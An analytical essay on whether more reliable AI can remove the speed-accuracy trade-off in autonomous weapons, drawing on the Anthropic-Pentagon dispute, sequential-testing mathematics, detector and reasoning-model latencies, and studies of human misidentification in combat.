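# Will More Reliable AI End the Trade-off Between Speed and Accuracy in Weapons?

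## The trade-off and the claim that better AI will end it

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the rule that a given decision-maker with given information makes more mistakes when deciding sooner. Suppose an air-defence crew sees an unidentified aircraft on its radar, heading for the base the crew protects. The crew can fire now or watch for ten more seconds. In that time the aircraft may answer a radio call, turn onto an airline route or begin an attack run, any of which would improve the crew's judgement. If the aircraft is a bomber, though, waiting brings it closer to releasing its weapons. Firing at once best protects the base from a bomber, but it also carries the greatest risk of shooting down an airliner.

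A computer can work through the same radar data in a fraction of a second, and this speed is a large part of the military case for letting machines decide when to fire. Critics answer that these machines also make mistakes, which can cancel the advantage of speed. Some reply that this objection is temporary, because AI will become both faster and more accurate than any human.

### Weapons, accuracy and the two kinds of error

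An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition comes from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons of the US Department of Defense (which now also uses the name Department of War). It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human".

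Autonomous weapons are old by this definition. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the office that rewrote the directive. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he gave the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, which then picks out the missiles and fires at them. Horowitz said about 40 militaries have such systems, the first of which date from the early 1980s. With a homing missile, by contrast, a person chooses the target and the missile only steers towards it. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

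Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how its operators are ordered to use it as well as on how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the Altius is semi-autonomous when used that way.

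Accuracy is the share of decisions or shots that are right, averaged over a stated set of conditions. Reliability is how dependably a system performs as intended across the conditions it will meet, including bad ones. A weapon that correctly identifies 99 of 100 aircraft in trials over open sea in clear weather has an accuracy of 99 percent in those trials. That figure is weak evidence of its reliability if the weapon will spend the war in crowded airspace under heavy jamming. The defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that an autonomous system may well outperform people under normal conditions but may fail badly outside the bounds of its programming, because it cannot set aside its instructions as a person can.

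There are two kinds of error: a miss, in which an attack on the right target fails to hit it, and a misidentification, in which the attack is on something that should not have been a target. The air-defence crew's missile flying past a bomber is a miss, while its missile bringing down an airliner is a misidentification. Better steering reduces only misses, and it makes a missile fired at the wrong aircraft more likely to hit it. Horowitz described a missile that flies a set distance, switches on a sensor, finds a radar and destroys it. The guidance has worked perfectly even if the radar stood on the roof of a hospital. He also pointed out that modern guided weapons are far more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War. That progress came largely from reducing misses, whereas the dispute over autonomous weapons is mostly about misidentification, since these weapons take over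 the choice of target.

### How unreliable speed hurts the user

A fast weapon that errs often can harm the side that fires it. Every miss uses ammunition the crew may soon need and leaves the attacker in place. A misidentification can destroy a friendly aircraft, kill civilians or, in a crisis, start fighting that both states wanted to avoid. Speed adds to these losses when the weapon is wrong. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it, which depends on the task, the surroundings and the delay before correction. A gun that attacks a new target every three seconds will attack about ten wrong targets if its operator needs thirty seconds to notice the error and shut it down. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot gives the operator a chance to stop it after the first. In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous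 weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, while others of the same type fail in the same way at the same time.

### The objection and the reply

The reliability objection is that autonomous weapons should not be used, or are not worth using, because they fail too often. It has a humanitarian version, about harm to civilians, and a military version, about whether the weapons help the side that uses them. Even a general who did not care about civilians would have reason to take the military version seriously.

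Scharre described the debate over banning autonomous weapons in a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*. Supporters of a ban argued that the weapons would be prone to attacking civilians by accident. Opponents granted that this might be true at the time, but said that the technology would improve and might someday be better than humans. In partial support of the opponents, Scharre noted that machines already outperformed people in certain benchmark tests of object recognition, though they were also easy to fool. He added that if self-driving cars could reduce deaths on the road, weapons that chose their own targets might reduce unnecessary killing in war. He warned that a case against these weapons based only on what machines could not yet do might soon be out of date.

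The reply is therefore that autonomous weapons err too often now because the technology is immature, but that it is improving and will pass human performance, at which point the reliability objection will have lost its force. The argument does not require a perfect machine. People also misidentify targets, sometimes with terrible results, and a weapon that did so less often than the soldiers it replaced would be an improvement.

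The version of the claim that Scharre reported in 2017 was cautious, since "may someday be better than humans" does not specify the task or the conditions. It is a much stronger claim that machines will be faster and more accurate than any human, and a further one that the trade-off itself will end, which needs a formal definition before anyone can test it. The comparison also needs a stated baseline. By Horowitz's standard, a weapon is ready for use if it is at least as good as existing weapon systems, which does not require it to be better than a person. That standard may be easy to meet in tasks that people do poorly with existing weapons.

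Scharre's own earlier work counts against the reply. He argued in 2016 that better design and testing can make accidents with complex systems rarer but can never rule them out. Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept this and still maintain that a low enough accident rate would be tolerable. The disagreement is then about how low the rate can go in war and how much damage each failure does.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

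The leading current example of the reliability objection comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The US military has used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive published his reasons on 26 February.

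In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's frontier AI systems (the most advanced general-purpose models) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today", and that without proper oversight nobody could rely on them to show the critical judgement that trained troops do. Yet he allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

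Amodei's offer to help improve these weapons suggests that he does not oppose them on principle. He accepts the reply's main premise, that reliability can rise, but still refuses to supply the technology for this use now. His statement includes no error rate or test that would show when the technology was reliable enough, so even a reader who agrees with it could not tell whether next year's model would satisfy him.

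The dispute escalated within a day. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reported a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, after which Anthropic could lose a $200 million contract or be labelled a "supply-chain risk". The government normally keeps that label for companies from adversary countries. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to apply the label. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

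The same judge ruled for Anthropic again in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). These cases concern free speech, due process and the government's powers over its suppliers, so they do not settle whether an AI system can be trusted to choose a target.

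Pentagon officials argued mostly about who should decide. They held that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave a practical reason in a podcast interview, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* (2026). He said Anthropic kept offering exceptions for particular scenarios, which could not work because he could not foresee every military use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account of the talks.

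Michael's scenarios do concern speed. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an automatic response would carry little risk because the engagement takes place in space. In another, a laser shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep. These cases favour a machine because a person would have little time to act and few innocent objects are likely to be in the line of fire. An unidentified aircraft in airspace shared with airliners is a harder case, and Michael's examples do not show that the same weapon would be safe there. He said of autonomous warfare that "someday it'll be real", and that earlier versions were starting to appear. Nolan reported that the department had said publicly that it had no intention of removing humans from targeting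 decisions.

The Department of Defense's own rules require autonomous weapons to be reliable. The 2023 text of its directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires systems robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) then asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or sped up fielding.

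Horowitz had a different complaint. He thought Anthropic's position reasonable but its wording harmful, because when the company says "fully autonomous weapons", "nobody knows what they mean". Amodei did define the term, as weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and attack of targets. A Phalanx running on automatic while a sailor watches and can switch it off is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but arguably not a fully autonomous one under Amodei's. Amodei also praised the "partially autonomous" weapons in use in Ukraine. Horowitz said some drones there can continue to a target by themselves over the last kilometre if jamming cuts the radio link.

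The type of AI matters as much as the degree of autonomy. Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that large language models, the technology behind Claude, are not ready for this use, and said that to his knowledge the Pentagon had not been trying to build weapons around them. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a remote data centre cannot control it. A more plausible weapon would carry a small image-recognition program on board, trained on pictures of, say, one kind of Russian tank. Such a program has different strengths and weaknesses from a large language model, so progress in chatbots is at best indirect evidence about it.

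### Objections that better technology could not remove

Amodei gave different reasons for his two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and part of his worry was that powerful AI can assemble scattered data into a picture of any person's life. Better AI strengthens that objection, but his objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as AI became more reliable.

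One way to separate the two kinds of objection is to ask which would still apply to a weapon that never misidentified a target. Scharre raised nearly the same question in the World Economic Forum article when he asked whether people should keep some decisions in war for themselves, "not because machines can't, but because they ought not to". Those who say yes often appeal to dignity. They argue that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person when no human has weighed that person's death, however accurate the machine is. Others appeal to responsibility. They argue that someone must answer for each killing, and that a commander who released a weapon without knowing whom it would attack cannot fully do so.

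Horowitz rejects the argument from responsibility, at least for the United States. Existing law already requires a human to be accountable for any use of force, from a bow and arrow to an autonomous weapon, and somebody always activates the weapon. If a system with that accountability hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old, he thinks little of the ethical case against it remains. Just Security describes a harder case. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters, the drones hunt down single tanks, and one of the attacks breaks the laws of war. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held accountable. Better image recognition might make such attacks rarer without settling who is to blame for them.

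The question of whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake, to take Scharre's example, has a correct answer, and a machine can be more or less accurate about it. How many civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain is a matter of judgement. Where people disagree about the right answer, there is no agreed standard for measuring a machine's accuracy. Some questions fall between these two kinds.

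Public campaigns often raise both kinds of objection at once. In November 2026, after states at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but not to start treaty negotiations, the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed its call for binding rules. As Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the Committee wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and also those that directly target people. Better engineering could in time reduce the number of unpredictable weapons, but the ban on targeting people would apply however well a weapon worked. Horowitz warned against conflating moral objections with doubts about whether the weapons would work. What follows addresses only those doubts.

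## What would have to be true for the trade-off to disappear

A prediction that better AI will end the speed-accuracy trade-off could mean that machines will make fewer mistakes than people, however long both have to decide. It could also mean that machines' errors will be too rare to matter. Taken literally, it means that waiting will no longer make a machine more accurate, so its user loses nothing by letting it decide at once.

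A machine can be more accurate than people at every speed but still make too many errors and benefit from more time. In an invented example, a trained operator misjudges 30 percent of unidentified aircraft after watching for one second and 10 percent after five. A machine misjudges 10 percent after one second and 2 percent after five. Even 2 percent would be far too many near a busy airport. The four extra seconds also remove four-fifths of the machine's errors, so a commander using it still has to choose between firing early and being right more often.

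Errors can also become too rare to matter, even if waiting would still reduce them. If a machine errs once in a million decisions after one second and once in ten million after five, its user could probably ignore the trade-off, depending on how many decisions the machine makes and how much harm each error does. The trade-off can also disappear while errors remain common. If a machine is wrong about one aircraft in twenty, and observing them for longer would not correct those errors, waiting does not make it more accurate.

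### How evidence turns into time

Statisticians have had an exact account of the trade-off since the 1940s. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out a procedure suited to factory inspection. The inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as there is strong enough evidence that the batch is good or bad, rather than fixing the sample size in advance.

The air-defence crew can use the same procedure. Suppose that an aircraft is equally likely to be a bomber or an airliner before the first look. After each radar reading, the crew calculates how many times more probable that reading would be if the aircraft were a bomber than if it were an airliner. The natural logarithm of this number is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the reading favours a bomber and negative when it favours an airliner. The crew adds each new value to a running total.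 It keeps watching until the total either reaches an upper threshold, in which case it declares a bomber, or falls to an equal and opposite lower threshold, in which case it declares an airliner.

A crew that will accept an error rate e should put the thresholds at plus and minus ln((1 − e)/e), which is about 4.6 for an error rate of 1 percent and 6.9 for 0.1 percent. Let k stand for the average evidence per look in favour of the truth. When the test stops, the total has reached the correct threshold with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e, so on average it equals (1 − 2e) times the threshold. Each look contributes k on average, which gives the expected number of looks:

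expected looks ≈ (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e) / k

The formula is approximate because the last look usually carries the total slightly past the threshold. At ten looks a second it gives these average decision times:

| Error rate | Weaker system (k = 0.05) | Better system (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 1% | 9.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 0.1% | 13.8 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
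| 0.01% | 18.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

A look is worth about as much as a yes-or-no clue that is right 58 times in 100 when k = 0.05, and about 66 times in 100 when k = 0.2. This modest improvement in each look makes the better system four times faster at every error rate. If the weaker system is a person and the better one is a machine, the machine makes fewer errors than the person at every speed.

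Yet the machine still needs more time to be more accurate. Cutting its error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes its decisions take about 50 percent longer, the same proportion as for the person. Once errors are fairly rare, each further tenfold cut raises the threshold by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten), which adds about 4.6 seconds for the weaker system and a little over one second for the better one. A higher k reduces this extra time, but no finite k brings it to zero.

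Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, of all tests with the same error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, so a better way of combining the readings would not help. An AI system can beat the times in the table only by extracting more evidence from each look or by taking more looks per second. Once it has extracted everything a radar reading contains about the aircraft's identity, any further gain has to come from the sensors.

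Psychologists use a continuous version of the same test, the drift-diffusion model, to describe how people and animals decide. Noisy evidence builds up over time until it crosses one of two thresholds and triggers a choice (Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall, 2014, *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*). *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives the equation as dX = μ dt + σ dW, where X is the accumulated evidence, μ (the drift rate) is its average rate of growth, and σ dW is random noise. The log-likelihood ratio grows on average by 2μ²/σ² per unit of time, so doubling the drift rate relative to the noise makes decisions four times faster, as in the table.

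The model is useful here because it separates ability from caution. A study of how listeners follow one voice among several, *Selective spatial attention to competing speakers in azimuth and depth*, fits separate values for the drift rate, the distance between the thresholds, and the time taken by sensing and movement. Better technology can raise a weapon's drift rate and shorten its sensing and movement time, but somebody still has to decide how far apart the thresholds should be.

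A crew can balance speed against accuracy by minimising a weighted sum of decision time and error rate, which Pirrone and colleagues call Bayes risk. Suppose that, with the weaker system, the best error rate by this measure is 1 percent. With the better system and the same weights, the best error rate is about 0.24 percent, reached in 3.0 seconds. The crew could reach 1 percent in 2.3 seconds, but it gets a lower weighted sum by using some of the time saved to reduce errors further, so it still trades speed for accuracy.

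Pirrone and colleagues also describe a case with no trade-off. If two options are equally valuable, neither choice is a mistake, so it is best to pick either one as fast as possible. For example, a gun that faces two identical missiles and has time to shoot down both can start with either. This doesn't apply to deciding whether an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner, because one of those answers is wrong.

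### Errors that waiting cannot remove

The formula assumes that each look is independent of the others. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that an infinite number of independent observations would allow a decision with no chance of error. On that assumption, an observer can be as accurate as needed by taking more looks.

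In practice, successive looks repeat much of the same information, as when two radar returns come from the same aircraft at the same angle a tenth of a second apart. If only every fifth look gives the weaker system new information, it needs 45 seconds instead of nine to reach 1 percent. This kind of overlap slows the system but doesn't limit how accurate it can eventually become.

Systematic error creates an error floor, the error rate that remains however long a system observes. Suppose the system misreads 5 percent of objects the same way every time it looks, perhaps because it mistakes one type of transport plane for a bomber. (Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception can both produce such errors.) Every look at that plane adds evidence for the wrong answer, and the total climbs towards the wrong threshold. If it climbs as fast as it would towards the right one for other aircraft,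 the overall error rate is 5 percent plus nine-tenths of the rate in the formula. A crew that sets its thresholds for a 1 percent error rate gets 5.9 percent, and one that sets them for 0.1 percent gets about 5.1 percent, but longer observation cannot bring the rate below 5 percent.

If the better system in the table misreads the same objects, it has the same minimum error rate and reaches it four times sooner. That minimum does not show up in its running total. When the system stops at a threshold of 6.9, the total implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, but the true chance is about fifty times higher.

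An experiment with eye charts shows the same pattern in commercial AI models. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave four chatbots charts containing 61 copies of the letter E and asked which way each one pointed. On some charts all the letters pointed the same way, so a model had 61 chances to read one direction. In its default "Fast" mode, Claude scored 100 percent on the chart where every E pointed down but 0.0 percent on the chart where every E pointed up. It read most of the upward letters as pointing down, so a majority vote of its 61 answers would also have been wrong.

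Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. An engineer who checked only whether repeated looks agreed would have passed Gemini in Fast mode, which gave one answer for the whole chart in 96 percent of trials with uniform charts. Its accuracy across all the E charts was only 43.0 percent.

An error floor is specific to a system and its setting, and engineers can lower it. Claude read the upward-pointing chart perfectly when the researchers used it through its programming interface, though the experiment could not isolate why. Adding a second system also helps if it makes different mistakes. Wasif and colleagues found that a model's agreement with the majority of all the models' answers tracked its accuracy almost exactly, but they warned that any bias the models in a majority share will also affect the majority's answer. For a weapon, adding a second sensor with different weaknesses might improve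 accuracy more than giving the first sensor ten extra seconds.

### Evidence that has not yet arrived

Time also limits accuracy when the facts that would settle the question do not exist yet. A bomber and an airliner may fly the same course at the same height until one of them turns. Before the turn, nothing in their tracks distinguishes them, so k is close to zero for any observer that relies on the tracks, however fast its processor.

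If the aircraft turns after eight seconds and useful evidence then arrives at the rates in the table, the weaker system reaches an error rate of 1 percent after about 17 seconds in total, and the better one after a little over 10. The better system has a fourfold advantage in processing evidence but decides less than twice as fast, because both systems must wait for the turn. Even a system that processed evidence instantly would have to wait those eight seconds.

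Other information can fill part of the gap. The crew may know the airline timetable or receive an identification signal from the aircraft, and it can radio the pilot to seek more evidence. A machine that used all these sources at once could sometimes decide well before the turn. But if the pilot has not yet decided what to do, no sensor can detect the decision, and the machine has to rely on how often pilots in that position attack.

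*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes when it is worth waiting for more evidence if someone wants the greatest reward from a series of decisions in a fixed time and the evidence is equally clear throughout. The trade-off almost disappears at both extremes, because very clear evidence requires little waiting and, with no useful evidence, the best policy is to guess at once. The longest waits are best between these extremes. An aircraft that may soon turn doesn't meet the assumption of equally clear evidence. Its evidence is poor now but may become clear in a few seconds, which is a reason to wait even when the current observations are useless.

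### When the opponent sets the time available

Pirrone and colleagues give the example of an animal feeding where predators hunt. If it waits until it is sure that a movement in the grass is a predator, it may be killed, but if it runs from every movement, it loses food. How long it has to decide depends on the predator's speed, which the animal does not control.

The same is true of much air defence, so an opponent can cancel the gain from a better machine. Suppose a crew using the weaker system in the table has nine seconds to decide and misidentifies 1 percent of aircraft. It then buys the better system, which needs only 2.3 seconds to achieve the same error rate. If the opponent's attacks also become four times faster, the crew has only 2.3 seconds, and its error rate is the same 1 percent as before either side improved. The crew still needs the new system, because the old one would misidentify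 about 16 percent of aircraft in that time.

If the opponent improves less, the crew keeps part of its gain. For example, if attacks become only twice as fast, the better system has four and a half seconds, enough to cut its error rate to about one in 8,000. These times are averages, and a strict deadline would make the results somewhat worse because some aircraft take much longer than average to identify.

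A defender has less time to decide when the opponent's weapons arrive sooner or its machines decide to fire sooner. Better image recognition does not make an opponent's drone fly faster, so a base defending itself against slow drones may keep most of what it gains from more reliable AI. If both sides have machines that can fire first, each has a reason to use technical progress to act faster, and accuracy may then improve very little.

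### Computing time inside AI systems

The delays discussed so far come from gathering more evidence. AI systems also face a speed-accuracy trade-off when processing evidence they already have. For weapons, the most relevant systems are object detectors, which find objects in an image, label them and draw a box around each.

Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, built a family of detectors that lets the user choose how much speed to trade for accuracy. Higher image resolution helps the detector find small objects, and dividing the image into smaller patches also raises accuracy, but both take more computation. The researchers could compare thousands of such configurations after training the network once. They measured average precision on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing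 the boxes well, not the percentage of objects identified correctly. The smallest version scored 48.0 in 2.3 milliseconds on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor, the medium version 54.7 in 4.4 milliseconds and the largest 60.1 in 17.2 milliseconds.

Technical progress shifts this curve. RF-DETR's smallest version roughly matched the medium versions of two older detectors, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, in less than half the time. In timings from *GTR* (2026), the large version of the newer GTR family scored 58.9 in 1.9 milliseconds, while RF-DETR's extra-large version took 3.2 milliseconds to score 58.6. Each generation was faster and more accurate than the last, as the defenders of autonomous weapons would expect. But within each family, the slower versions were still more accurate. GTR's small version took only 1.2 milliseconds but scored 53.6.

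For many weapons these differences would be too small to matter. The smallest RF-DETR model is about 15 milliseconds faster than the largest, and a missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers 15 metres in that time. The gap would probably be wider on the weaker processor that a small drone can carry, and the largest network may be too slow for a detector that must examine many images a second. But when a system has to identify an aircraft, waiting for evidence usually takes longer than running the detector. An air-defence system that waits seconds for an aircraft to turn could run the slowest of these models many times in the meantime.

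Computing time is a bigger problem for reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering. They are unlikely to steer a drone, but armed forces already use language models for slower work such as planning. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. In the eye-chart experiment, Grok's fast mode read 64.1 percent of the letters correctly, and a typical trial took 8 seconds. Its "Thinking" mode read 96.6 percent correctly, but a typical trial took 85 seconds. These times are rough because the researchers measured them with a stopwatch and included the operator's handling of the chatbot.

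The extra time also removed some errors that would have looked like an error floor in the fast mode. When the models reasoned for longer, Grok's score on the upward-pointing chart rose from 64.3 to 100 percent, but Claude's rose from zero to only 35.1 percent. Longer computation can therefore correct some systematic mistakes without new evidence, but how many depends on the model.

*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, found that longer reasoning correlated with more correct answers on every type of question, after allowing for difficulty. The benefit of a larger reasoning budget varied greatly between models, however, and gains tend to level off as the budget grows. With *Tyler* (2026), a method that adds hidden reasoning steps to a small language model, the first increase in the budget for these steps raised accuracy by 3.97 percentage points and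 added half a second. A further increase raised accuracy by only 0.17 points and added 0.95 seconds.

More reasoning can eventually make a model's answers worse, so extra time can stop helping well before the model stops making errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy at first rises with the length of reasoning, then declines as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. A model may reach the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. This may have happened to GPT in the eye-chart experiment, where it scored 97.0 percent in 70 seconds in its fast mode but 93.3 percent in 104 seconds when it reasoned for longer.

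The delays can be long by military standards. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) estimated that full reasoning runs took an average of 72.6 seconds across a range of models and benchmarks, compared with 16.5 seconds for a method that cuts the reasoning short. The Pentagon's technology chief has given the example of a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds for a response. An average full run would take about four-fifths of that time before anyone could act on the answer.

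The best evidence that the trade-off can nearly disappear comes from a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, the score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, though it was 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort at all. With different software, which preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, the model scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level. Extra effort could add at most about three points because the model had almost mastered the task.

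But reasoning effort is an imperfect stand-in for time. ARC Prize reported costs in dollars, and with the standard software the run cost $26,098 at maximum effort and $38,166 at low effort. Thinking harder about each move may have let the model finish in fewer moves. The puzzles also wait for the player's next move, so a slow answer carries no penalty. The results show that a system can become so good at one kind of task that further thought adds little. An air-defence system might reach that point with clear images of familiar aircraft, but it would still have to wait for the unidentified aircraft to turn.

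## The case that machines will be both faster and more accurate

Few defenders of autonomous weapons say that a machine will gain nothing from waiting. They say that machines will be both faster and more accurate than people. The argument has three premises:

1. People who must decide quickly in combat make many mistakes, and training can do little about it.
2. The error rate of machines is falling.
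3. The progress that machines make in tests and civilian products carries over to combat.

Machines already decide faster than people in many tasks, so if the premises are true, machines should eventually win on both counts.

The second premise must be that machines will make fewer errors than people on the same task, in no more time, and not merely that machines will improve. Suppose soldiers misidentify 10 percent of targets, while a machine's error rate falls from 40 percent to 20 and then levels off because its remaining errors are systematic. The machine still errs twice as often as the soldiers. A high human error rate makes this standard easier to meet, which helps explain why defenders of these weapons write so much about human failings.

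### What the defenders claim

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could behave more ethically in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine data from many sources faster than a person could. It need not feel fear or anger. Arkin also thought that robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human habit under stress of fitting new information to an existing belief.

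The first of these advantages comes from being able to wait. A soldier who may be shot while deciding has a reason to fire early, whereas a robot that its commander is willing to lose can keep watching. The robot gains accuracy by deciding more slowly, so it still trades speed for accuracy. It loses this advantage when it is guarding something else. A gun defending a ship cannot wait long to confirm that an incoming object is a missile, even if the gun itself is expendable.

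Arkin later qualified his prediction in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He thought robots could comply with the laws of war better than humans, especially in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He had wars between states in mind more than counterinsurgency, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. His criterion also required the robot to carry out its mission at least as well as a soldier would; without that condition, a robot could meet the criterion by never firing.

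Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, wrote in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have or will. In a 2025 reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he was more careful, calling it possible, but not certain, that the weapons would eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do in many situations. He wrote that this might happen in the near future for combat in the air and at sea, but that for close fighting in dense cities it might take decades or never happen.

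Under Heller's standard, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Because the standard applies to each situation separately, evidence could prove his claim wrong in one setting without disproving it in others. If these weapons never meet the standard, he writes, he will join the campaign to ban them.

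In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, T. X. Hammes relies little on accuracy. Both sides in Ukraine fly hundreds of drones at a time and jam each other's radio links. Hammes argues that autonomous drones would not need those links, and that autonomy is the only practical way to use thousands of drones at once. He thinks it would be immoral to send citizens to war without the weapons to win. For these reasons, an army might want autonomous weapons even if they made more mistakes than human pilots, so his essay adds little support to the claim that they will make fewer.

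### Human error under pressure

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes his own misidentification. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

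Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account, every report he received supported the same conclusion, so a computer with only those reports would have had little basis for flagging a problem. It would have needed other evidence to do better, such as the exact position of every Ranger on the ridge.

Heller traces several well-known disasters to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, mistook an approaching Iranian airliner with 290 people on board for an attacker, and the ship shot it down. The crew had thought more than once that it might be civilian, and the ship's combat system correctly showed it climbing. In 2015 US forces in Afghanistan attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, killing dozens of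 civilians. They had assumed it was a Taliban base, and they took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, although arches are common in the region. In 2021 an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. The operators had been expecting a suicide attack from the same place, in a car of the same make and model.

A few more seconds of observation might not have prevented any of these attacks, because the observers interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. People have error floors too, so a machine with systematic errors could still be an improvement if its floor were lower.

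An experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath (1993), which Heller also describes, comes closest to the air-defence crew's problem. Naval officers trained in air defence judged how threatening incoming aircraft were in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. They could compare the tracks with airline routes and timetables, listen to radio traffic and watch for changes in height and speed. The officers neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable each source was. The order in which the evidence arrived strongly affected their judgements, and they gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

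Wald's test would avoid all of these mistakes if its probabilities were right, because it accounts for how common each kind of aircraft is and how informative each reading is, and the order of the readings does not change the total. A machine could therefore outperform these officers with the same sensors. This is probably the strongest argument for the first premise. Its weakness is that a machine with systematic errors would have the wrong probabilities.

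Other studies that Heller cites put numbers on the effects of stress and fatigue:

| Who took part | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 US soldiers | Simulated combat | 62 percent failed to hit three targets in four |
| New York police, 1998–2006 | Returning fire | Hit their target 18 percent of the time |
| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40 percent |
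| Soldiers | After a demanding 49-minute mental task | 16 percent more likely to shoot at a target in error |
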